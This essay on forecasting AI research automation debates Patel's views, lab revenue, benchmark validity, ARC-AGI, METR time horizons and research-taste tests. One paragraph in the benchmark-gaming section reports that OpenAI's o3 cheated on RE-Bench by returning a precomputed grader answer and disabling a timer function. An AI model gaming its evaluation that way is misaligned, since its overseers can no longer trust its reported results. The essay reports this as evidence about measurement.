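The example proves some delay, but a delay of months in adopting one of the most successful AI products is far too short to explain why AI had not taken over most office work. Patel's own business suggests that AI's ability matters too. He uses AI every day and doesn't have to wait for a large company's approval. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. He still thought it "totally wrong" that such a model could automate all white-collar work.

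Some of the missing usefulness may be due to a lack of good products built around the models, rather than to slow customers or weak models. A reader who commented on Patel's argument at Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out that Claude would be much less valuable for programming if people could use it only through a chat window, and that Claude Code took serious engineering to make. Without coding agents, the reader argued, Patel would have concluded that the best models were useless for coding. Other kinds of work might still lack an equivalent product. Claude's CORE-Bench score jumped after a change of scaffold, which shows that the software around a model can make a large difference. The reader also thought that slow adoption was a valid explanation in the case of agents that are good but not yet reliable. The two sides nearly agree on this case, because an unreliable agent lacks an ability and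 customers also have a good reason to wait.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Patel about what the missing transformation shows, although critics often group all three with the skeptics. Patel took it as a sign that the models lacked something important, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it because they think institutions adapt slowly. As evidence, they cite a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, that described what the world would look like in 2026. Its predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but its predictions about the effects on society were mostly not even in the right direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. One forecaster's record can't establish a general rule, but it shows that someone can predict AI's abilities accurately and still be wrong about their consequences.

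In their essay on the missing quadrant, Kapoor and colleagues chart this on two axes: how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously the person takes the bottlenecks between AI's abilities and their effects. Many AI executives score high on the first and low on the second, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that some of the industry's strongest critics do too. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions from disruption score low on the first and high on the second. The missing quadrant is for people who score high on both, and Kapoor and colleagues place themselves and their new research organization, STABL, there.

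Kapoor and colleagues illustrate it with medicine. If someone predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, a skeptic may reply that the bottleneck is not drug discovery but clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but then ask whether drug testing could be made faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. They treat a bottleneck as a problem that people might solve, so their position is hard to describe as a series of excuses for why AI will disappoint. It also means that knowing about a bottleneck is of little use to a forecaster without knowing how long people will take to remove it.

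Most of the adoption argument doesn't apply to AI research automation, because researchers at AI companies can use new models before anyone else and want them to work. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites figures that show how quickly these companies adopt AI. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer of 2026 and over $7,000 worth by the end of August. At Anthropic, Claude led under 1% of AI research and development work in February and more than 26% in August.

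If a model could automate research and a lab had enough computing power, the lab would probably find out within months. The 10% in the Bayesian example is therefore much easier to defend for an AI lab than for the whole economy. If models pass a test that was supposed to suffice for automating research, and the labs that own them still depend on human researchers a year later, slow adoption is a poor explanation. By the same reasoning, Kapoor and Narayanan can't use the slowness of hospitals and law firms to argue that AI research will stay dependent on people. They need their other obstacle, open-ended research. Their evidence for it comes from shadow evaluations, in which researchers took questions from their own unpublished papers and graded agents' attempts to answer them.

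### Revenue as a measure of ability

Patel's evidence that the models lacked something was mostly financial. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay he wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, that businesses would pay trillions for AI with the same abilities, and that the labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. Four orders of magnitude looks exaggerated. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $30 billion at the start of 2026. In his interview with Amodei, Patel put all human wages, of which knowledge workers earn only part, at upwards of $50 trillion. That is about 1,700 times the labs' run rate, or a little over three orders of magnitude more.

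Revenue has some advantages over a benchmark. Nobody has to decide which questions to include, and customers usually stop paying for a product that doesn't help them. The optimists Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also use revenue, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, as one way to forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers, but they agree with Patel that revenue is some evidence of ability.

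But revenue also depends on price. If several companies sold AI workers as good as people, competition would push the price down toward the cost of running them, which might be a small fraction of a human wage. AI could then do a large share of the world's office work while its makers earned far less than $50 trillion. Patel himself expected competition among the labs to stay fierce, and if he is right, low revenue is weaker evidence that AI lacks ability than he suggested.

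Revenue is an even worse measure of progress in automating AI research. When Claude runs an experiment at Anthropic, nobody outside the company pays for it. A lab could automate most of its research while its revenue barely moved, at least until it sold the resulting models. A company could also earn hundreds of billions of dollars from customer service and ordinary programming with models that couldn't conduct research.

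### Patel's forecasts for 2030

In December 2025 Patel predicted that by 2030 the models would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year but would not have automated all knowledge work. The revenue part has moved quickly:

| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | About $21 billion | $30 billion |
| July–August 2026 | $65 billion | Over $40 billion | $105 billion |
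| October–November 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion | About $131 billion |

Anthropic's latest figure comes from a securities filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's comes from a Wall Street Journal report described in Pritchard's *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports* (2026). The total is rough because the two companies count revenue differently and estimates for OpenAI differ. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) put OpenAI at about $70 billion only days before the Journal's report. Including Google and the other labs would raise the total.

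On these numbers, the two companies passed $100 billion about three years before Patel's date and could easily overshoot his forecast. Their combined run rate more than quadrupled in 2026, and even if it only doubled each year after that, it would reach about a trillion dollars at the end of 2029. Revenue will stay in the hundreds of billions only if growth slows a lot. Growth may already be slowing, since OpenAI's run rate was flat in the latest report. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing also warns that growth may slow sharply.

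Other people with long timelines had expected much less. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, Ege Erdil recalled that he had once imagined the leading labs earning perhaps $30 billion to $100 billion a year after ten years. He conceded that he had been too conservative, and by then thought they would reach that level in 2028 or 2029. The labs' combined revenue run rate passed the top of his range in the summer of 2026.

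Patel's other prediction, that AI would not have automated all knowledge work by 2030, is still open, but it was safe. It fails only if AI automates all of it by then, and even someone who expects extremely capable models by 2028 could accept it if they think some employers will be slow to adopt them. A prediction that both sides would make gives little support to either, as Lakatos would have said. The revenue forecast was riskier because it set a ceiling as well as a floor, so revenue in the trillions would have counted against him by his own measure.

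On November 13, 2026, in the essay on mathematics and AI development, Patel wrote that he now expected superintelligence by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and that it would soon lead to AI at least as good as the best experts in every field. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier forecast, because if capable AI spreads as quickly as he argued in 2025, AI of that kind would automate nearly all knowledge work soon after it arrived.

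Patel changed his mind for reasons other than revenue. He cited METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Mathematics seems to have impressed him even more. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He argues that this kind of success matters more for AI research than for mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand things, while AI labs mainly want to know whether a new training method works.

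His reply to Ord undermines his own earlier claim about what an automated researcher would need. In 2025 he had found it "super implausible" that one could work out how to build AGI without the basic learning abilities of a child. He now thinks that AI can get very good at AI research while remaining worse than people at almost everything else, and that the research will then supply the missing abilities. He still thinks today's models are much less useful than their test scores suggest, but he no longer infers from this that progress in AI research will be slow. The abilities he once thought sufficient for AGI may have been too narrow for knowledge work in general but still be most of what a lab needs.

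Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, covers Patel's change of mind along with several others and complains that many of these people were correcting an earlier failure to update. The criticism is plausible in Patel's case, because someone who concludes after each passed test that the test was too narrow can easily give too little weight to how fast models are passing the tests.

### Bottlenecks that nobody has seen yet

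Patel's "X, Y, and Z" were obstacles he expected to discover but could not name. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, people don't recognize a bottleneck until it starts to hold them up, which is a reason to expect such obstacles. The essay's examples include the energy supply for data centers and reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for succeeding. The importance of these environments became clear only when they proved useful for inference scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer to get better answers.

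The mechanism is believable because people have little reason to study steps that aren't holding them up, and some difficulties, like reviewing huge amounts of AI-written code, arise only once a system is good enough to cause them. A forecaster who adds up the time needed to overcome each known obstacle will therefore tend to predict automation too early.

But in both precedents, companies began working on the bottleneck once people noticed it. By the end of 2025, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, a supply chain of companies was building reinforcement learning environments. For data centers, EconoTimes reports that Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. The two bottlenecks may have slowed progress, though nobody can say by how much, and it was still faster than most forecasters expected. The precedents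 are good evidence that more bottlenecks will appear, but not that they will hold back research for long.

By itself, the claim that unnamed bottlenecks exist can't be proven wrong before AI has fully automated research, but a skeptic can make it testable without naming them by predicting their combined effect. A builder who adds 20% to every estimate for unforeseen problems doesn't know what the problems will be, but after a dozen houses his customers can tell whether 20% was about right. Similarly, a skeptic could predict that when AI does most of the work that labs now consider automatable, overall progress will be at most, say, three times as fast as before. If it turned out to be ten times as fast, she would be wrong, regardless of which bottlenecks she had expected.

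The essay comes close to this when it contrasts its world of many hard bottlenecks with one in which people easily resolve the remaining bottlenecks and improvements in AI bring dramatic returns. Measurements of a lab's progress would differ between the two worlds, but the essay gives no threshold or date for telling them apart. It also allows for a mixture, in which progress is rapid wherever programs can check success, such as in making AI systems more efficient, and slow elsewhere. That may well be the most realistic possibility, but almost any result will fit it unless the skeptic who predicts it says in advance which kinds of progress will be slow.

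Narayanan has gone somewhat further in saying what would prove him wrong. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), he rejected the label of skeptic and defended the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He thus at least named a development that would make him give up the framework as a guide to the future. But he added that no milestone companies reach in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. His claim about slow institutions would therefore still hold even if a lab were fully automated.

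An allowance for unseen bottlenecks should also change with the evidence. If AI takes over one part of research after another and a new difficulty holds up the whole process each time, the allowance should grow. It should shrink if the labs keep speeding up and each new difficulty delays them by only a few weeks. A skeptic who keeps the allowance the same in both cases is not learning from the tests that models pass.

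## The counter-charge that benchmarks stop measuring what they were built to measure

How much a skeptic should learn from a passed test depends on what the test measured. Many skeptics answer the charge of goalpost-moving with a counter-charge that AI developers work toward whatever a benchmark rewards, so scores rise while the underlying ability improves less or not at all. An AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it is hard to believe that only the scores have improved. But scores may well be rising faster than abilities, and anyone who forecasts AI research automation from benchmarks needs to know how much faster.

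### Construct validity

Psychologists had this problem first. They can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they need a reason to think a questionnaire reflects it. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that anyone who interprets a test as a measure of such a quality has to do what they called construct validation. This means stating how the quality relates to things people can observe, and then checking. If patients who score high on an anxiety test are no more nervous than others before surgery, the test or the theory behind it is flawed. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies this requirement to AI.

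Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, made a similar complaint about benchmarks that researchers treated as measures of general ability, such as ImageNet for recognizing objects in photographs and GLUE for understanding language. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. One room is just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that the tasks in general benchmarks are similarly arbitrary, because teams used whatever was easily available instead of starting from a theory of the ability. They conclude that no dataset can measure general ability. That seems too strong, since intelligence tests are also an odd assortment of puzzles and still predict school grades fairly well. Researchers can test whether a benchmark also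 predicts anything outside itself.

Benchmark designers often give no evidence that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested concepts like harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A benchmark can still be a good measure even if its designers gave no evidence of its validity.

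Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared scores from 53 models and 56 benchmarks. If reasoning tests measure reasoning, their rankings of models should agree more with each other than with the rankings from knowledge tests. But they agreed with the knowledge tests about as well as with each other. The scoring method, such as multiple choice or grading by another AI model, was about twice as strong a predictor of which tests would agree as the ability they were supposed to measure. One test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Its questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is often that the text doesn't say, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

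Skeptics can cite this as evidence that a benchmark's label is a poor guide to what it measures. Optimists can answer that models better at one thing tend to be better at most things, so a gain on one test usually means gains elsewhere. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out this general ability. They also left out tests that need human graders or more than one exchange with the model. Agreement among short, automatically scored tests can't show that the same general ability extends to running a research project.

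### How scores get ahead of abilities

Part of the problem exists before any model takes the test, because designers choose tasks that are easy to score. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks were scored at least partly by exact matching, which requires a known answer. They also warn about reusing questions from the AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

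SWE-bench has the same weakness, because it checks bug fixes only against the project's tests. Software maintainers also care whether code is readable and whether it breaks something else. In early 2026, METR asked maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. Passing the tests does matter, since code that fails them is usually useless, but the score made the models look about twice as useful to a maintainer as they were.

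A score can also rise because test questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI measured this by writing about a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics questions. Some models did up to eight percentage points worse on the new problems, while the best models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Leaks have since affected harder tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the problem, for some tasks.

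Rewording the questions is an easier check. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares the original wording of six benchmarks with alternative wordings. On GSM8K, the median model answered 93.8% of the questions correctly in their original wording, 77.8% correctly under every wording, and 97.8% correctly under at least one. If models had simply memorized the original sentences, the original wording should have been unusually easy. But on every benchmark, some questions were harder in the original wording than in most of the others. There was no systematic advantage either way, so although the scores hid a good deal of inconsistency, they were not inflated overall.

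Contamination is a poor explanation for the most striking results in mathematics. Branford and Kraft object that OpenAI secretly funded FrontierMath and promised only verbally not to train on it. They are right that this was a bad way to run a benchmark. But models have since solved open problems, whose solutions could not have leaked because nobody had found them yet.

AI companies also pay experts to write training examples for the skills they want to improve. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. A model trained on this material will do better on finance tests, and probably at some finance work, but its score may be a poor measure of how well it does jobs that the bankers didn't cover. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that today's models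 are like a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests. He would expect a student who practiced for 100 hours and did nearly as well to have the better career.

The analogy explains why an employer can be disappointed despite a high score, but it is less reassuring for someone who expects AI research to be hard to automate. Labs know what their researchers do and can pay for 10,000 hours of practice at exactly those tasks. The resulting ability would be real, and it would fall short only where research keeps producing situations that nobody thought to include in the practice.

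Developers sometimes fit a whole system to one test. Branford and Kraft cite the suspicion that some teams tailored their training to SWE-bench, whose original tasks are all in Python. John Yang, one of the benchmark's creators, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that some systems failed when people tried them on other languages. Developers can also fit a scaffold to a test, for example by telling the model which files to look at first. Running the same system, unchanged, on different tasks is a way to check for this.

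Finally, a benchmark can stop measuring what it was built to measure because developers or the models themselves game it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, admitted that the company's team had "fudged" the results for its Llama 4 models "a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. In one run, o3 was asked to make a program faster. It found the answer the grader had already computed, returned it, and disabled a function that the timer depended on. On METR's larger set of software tasks, where models usually couldn't see how they would be scored, the rate was under 1%. This matters for AI research automation because a lab that hands experiments to AI systems needs some measure of success, and a system that games the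 measure may report progress where there is none.

### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI series is the clearest case of designers replacing a test each time AI systems learned to pass it. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no knowledge because Chollet wanted to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems.

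| Version | What the solver must do | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | Infer the rule behind a grid puzzle | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (preview of o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | The same, with harder rules | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Learn to play a game without instructions | Under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

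The second version of ARC-AGI fixed faults in the first. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the foundation behind the series had never measured human performance on the first version's hidden tasks under consistent conditions. Clever people could also solve over 97% of the tasks without much effort, so the test couldn't distinguish between levels of ability above that point.

The third version places an agent in a simple game with no stated rules, and the agent has to discover how to win. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, calls this version the first major change of format since 2019 and lists its new requirements, including exploration, memory and working out the goal. People could solve every game at release, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

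In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. The difference came from the software around the model, called a harness. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses it when it gets long. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the success to the harness.

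The headline goes too far, because GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% without the adapted setup, six months after the best models had scored under 1%. The extra software also contains nothing specific to puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July that the same two features, retained reasoning and compression, were ordinary settings for people building on its models. With them, the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Its low score without them had partly reflected the loss of its earlier reasoning. The adapted score is more relevant to what an AI researcher built on these models could do, since a lab would certainly turn the settings on. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

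The new versions did not move the goalposts in the strict sense, because the foundation announced each success and never made a top score on one version the definition of AGI. ARC Prize describes the purpose of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that can learn anything a person can, as efficiently as a person. Chollet also made the kind of risky prediction Lakatos wanted. In December 2024, just after o3 did so well on the first version, he predicted that it might score under 30% on the second, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored 3%. He had also named a stopping point, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

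The same history weakens the argument that the latest version proves AI has far to go. The first version lasted five years, the second less than two, and the third, on the adapted setup, about six months. The designers also look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a low initial score is partly a result of how they choose tasks. It shows that AI still has weaknesses, but not how common they are or whether any of them would slow AI research.

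A high score also proves less than the benchmark's name suggests. In the ARC Prize contest that ended in December 2026, one competitor's system scored 91.25% on the hidden tasks of the benchmark's second version (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A system built to win a puzzle contest can therefore come close to the score of one of the most capable general models, so inferring general ability from the score requires knowing which kind of system produced it.

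### Humanity's First Exam

Most benchmarks measure what a model can do at its best, but its users also care about how often it fails. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models' consistency with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

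Much of the drop is expected when a model has to answer correctly four times in a row. If it is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The error rate matters more in longer chains of work. Under the same assumptions, a model would complete 20 steps without a mistake 54% of the time and 100 steps only 5% of the time. AI research involves far more than 100 steps, so 97% accuracy on each step is far too low unless a system can notice and repair its errors. Researchers also make mistakes constantly, and research gets done because they catch many of them. The exam uses single questions without tools, so it can't measure how well a model catches its own mistakes.

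Kelly and colleagues also selected the questions for difficulty. Each family began with a question that at least one model had got wrong in four tries, and that reviewers thought would make the failure look absurd. The results therefore don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. They do show that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. An AI researcher that misreads graphs could usually read the numbers behind them instead.

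### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the measure behind Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, avoids a fixed maximum score. METR times skilled people on each task and then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

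An obvious objection is that no employer wants a worker who fails half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which in the original paper was about a fifth as long but grew at a similar rate. A deeper objection, which Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised in 2025, is that the time a task takes people is not a good measure of how hard it is for a machine, so the horizon depends on which tasks METR chose. METR could reply that length did predict success well within its own tasks. When it later estimated horizons in other fields, it found rapid growth in most of them, but the horizon for operating a computer by looking at the screen was 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software. A 12-hour horizon therefore applies to certain kinds of software work, not to jobs in general.

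The human times are also questionable. METR's testers were mostly new to the code they worked on, and on a sample of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular staff. A model that can do a task that takes a newcomer ten hours may therefore save an experienced researcher only one hour.

If benchmarks overstate every time horizon by the same factor, forecasts shift by a fixed delay. A tenfold overstatement puts models log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings behind, which is 23 months if horizons double every seven months and 13 if they double every four. A skeptic who wants a longer delay has to argue that the error is growing. It could grow if labs increasingly train on tasks like METR's while performance on messier work improves more slowly. METR's original paper tested for this and found that models did worse on messier tasks but had improved on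 them at about the same rate. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, though, so the finding doesn't extend to research in which nobody can say in advance what counts as success.

The measure has also run into saturation, the problem it was supposed to avoid. Its scale has no maximum, but the tasks used to test models only go up to a certain length, and by February 2026 METR was running out of long ones.

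### Timing developers with and without AI

METR has also tried to measure directly whether AI makes people faster. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Even afterwards, they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

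The best models at the time could solve more than 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but AI did not speed up the expert programmers in this experiment. The models lacked much of what the developers knew about their own code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions, so they spent much of their time reading and correcting code they didn't use. This is the best experimental support for the counter-charge, although it involved only 16 people.

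The result was soon out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought both figures probably understated the benefit, because some developers had refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lacked the tasks where AI would help most, and METR decided to redesign it.

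The refusals show that developers had come to value AI, but this is weaker evidence of a speedup than it sounds, because the first group judged their own speed so badly. However, a skeptic who still quotes the 19% slowdown is describing models from early 2025. In its late 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which helped change Patel's mind, METR itself attributed most of a large acceleration to AI.

### When the counter-charge becomes an excuse

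"It did not measure the real thing" is an available reply to any passed test. A skeptic who uses it every time, while citing each failed test as evidence, is breaking a rule of probability. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability, and a 20% chance that it will pass a test of it. If it fails, she will lower her 30% to 20%. Her present estimate has to be the average of her two possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is:

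0.30 = 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × x

This gives x = 0.70, so if the model passes, she should raise her estimate to 70%. If she would stay at 30% after a pass, she shouldn't have planned to lower her estimate after a failure. The more a pass would surprise her, the more it should raise her estimate.

A skeptic can reasonably change her view less after a model passes a benchmark if she learns something about that particular result, for example that the questions had leaked. But she or others can check for each cause of inflated scores by writing new questions, trying another programming language or reading what the model did. If she hasn't checked, or others have checked and found little, she has no new reason to discount the result, because her estimate already allowed for the possibility of drift.

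*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, shows how the asymmetry can arise. It took the wide gap between people and AI on a preview of ARC-AGI-3 to reveal that AI systems lacked the "autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". ARC Prize found that, by September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Either AI had acquired those capabilities in about six months or the games had never measured them. A skeptic who chooses the second explanation must also give up the inference that the earlier gap revealed a lack of those capabilities.

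Marcus partly avoided this trap. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the announcement, he called the result impressive and said that its robustness was the key question. He also predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". The prediction is useful because it is about something other than the test, but he didn't say which tasks or how many problems would count as "loads". The makers of SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, conceded more plainly. Their website used to say that ordinary people beat every model, with a human average of 83.7% from nine participants. They have crossed out that claim but left it legible.

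Optimists have an equivalent excuse for low scores, that someone ran the model badly. They turned out to be right about CORE-Bench and largely right about ARC-AGI-3. In both cases, someone ran the same model with better software and published a higher score. Without those results, there would have been little reason to accept the excuse.

### Saying in advance what a score should predict

The remedy is to state before the test what else a high scorer should be able to do, then check afterwards whether it can. Psychologists call how well a score predicts later performance its predictive validity. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) expresses the logic as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. The paper recommends defining the inference, specifying the conditions it depends on, collecting evidence for and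 against those conditions, and narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports.

Suppose a lab has a benchmark in which agents speed up the training code for a small model, and an agent scores 90%. An optimist infers that it could do the same for the lab's largest models. This inference holds only if the agent hadn't seen the solutions, the grader rewarded real speed, and tricks that work on small models also work on large ones. The optimist could predict that the agent, given a month with the lab's real code, will find at least half as many lasting improvements as an engineer would. A skeptic might predict fewer than a tenth as many. If the agent finds a third as many, both were wrong, but they have learned roughly what a score of 90% indicates about work on the lab's real code. If its improvements work only on small models, the optimist should limit the inference to small models.

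METR's first trial could have been a test of this kind. If the designers of a coding benchmark had said in 2024 that a model scoring 60% would make experienced developers faster on their own projects, the trial would have counted against that prediction within a year or so. But nobody had committed to a prediction based on the benchmark's score, so optimists could call the developers unusual and skeptics could call the benchmark worthless.

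These checks are slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, and their results go out of date. A score of 90% may predict useful work for one generation of models and much less for the next if developers have since trained on similar tasks. It could also predict more if the newer models are better at catching their own mistakes. A lab would have to repeat the comparison with each major model, perhaps on a small random sample of its real work, and agree beforehand on who decides which improvements count.

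## First point of disagreement: whether "lacks research taste" can be tested

Checking a test score against later work is especially hard for research taste, because experts often disagree about which research is good. It is easy to time a training run and see whether an agent made it faster, but much harder to check whether training speed was the right thing to work on. If no part of taste could be checked, the claim that AI lacks it could not be refuted and would be nearly useless as a forecast. In 2026 several groups tried to measure taste, and they had much more success measuring some parts than others.

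Research taste consists of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Suppose a lab's new model handles long documents poorly. Someone has to decide whether this fault deserves a month of work when the model has twenty others, and then design a small experiment that can distinguish a shortage of long training documents from a flaw in the model's architecture. If the experiment shows a 1% improvement, someone has to judge whether it is real or luck. A researcher can check that judgment within days by repeating the experiment, and will know by the end of the month whether the experiments were informative. It may take years to learn whether the problem was worth the month, and nobody will ever learn what the team would have found by working on something else.

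### How people used the word before the tests

A skeptic who now says choosing problems is the hard part is moving the goalposts only if "taste" used to mean something else. The general idea is old. *DeepResearch Arena* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks, quotes Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld's 1938 remark that formulating a problem is "often more essential than its solution".

The people Owen interviewed in 2024 expected choosing problems and interpreting results to be hard to automate, but disagreed about designing experiments. In December 2025 *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste, distinguished strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that people were still better at picking important problems, deciding which findings to believe and recognizing when to give up on an approach. It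 also discussed the objection that choosing problems matters most. The first published test of taste on which a model beat human experts came four months later.

Problem choice was therefore part of the claim from early on, but so were the other parts, and some people used "research taste" only for those. *TastyBench* quotes *AI 2027*, which predicted fast automation, using the term as another name for selecting experiments. A skeptic who accepted that usage in 2025 and switched to problem choice once models became good at selecting experiments would be moving the goalposts. This history defends the position better than it defends any particular person who holds it, because Anthropic didn't say who had raised the objection about problem choice, and Owen's interviewees were not all skeptics.

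### TasteVal and the compute multiplier

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results after someone else has chosen the problem. They wrote eight AI research tasks, on subjects like curating training data and making models resist adversarial prompts, and kept them secret so no model could train on them. They published a similar task that they had not used, in which the researcher must select 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) to train a small language model. The tokens come from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from raw web pages in nine languages. All nine languages count equally toward the score, but the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. Giving every language an equal share would mean going through the Zulu pages more than four times. A researcher with good taste would run a small experiment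 to learn whether that helps.

To keep coding skill out of the result, the model under test only describes experiments. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries them out and reports what happened without interpreting it. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts directed the same coding agent with the same computing time, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

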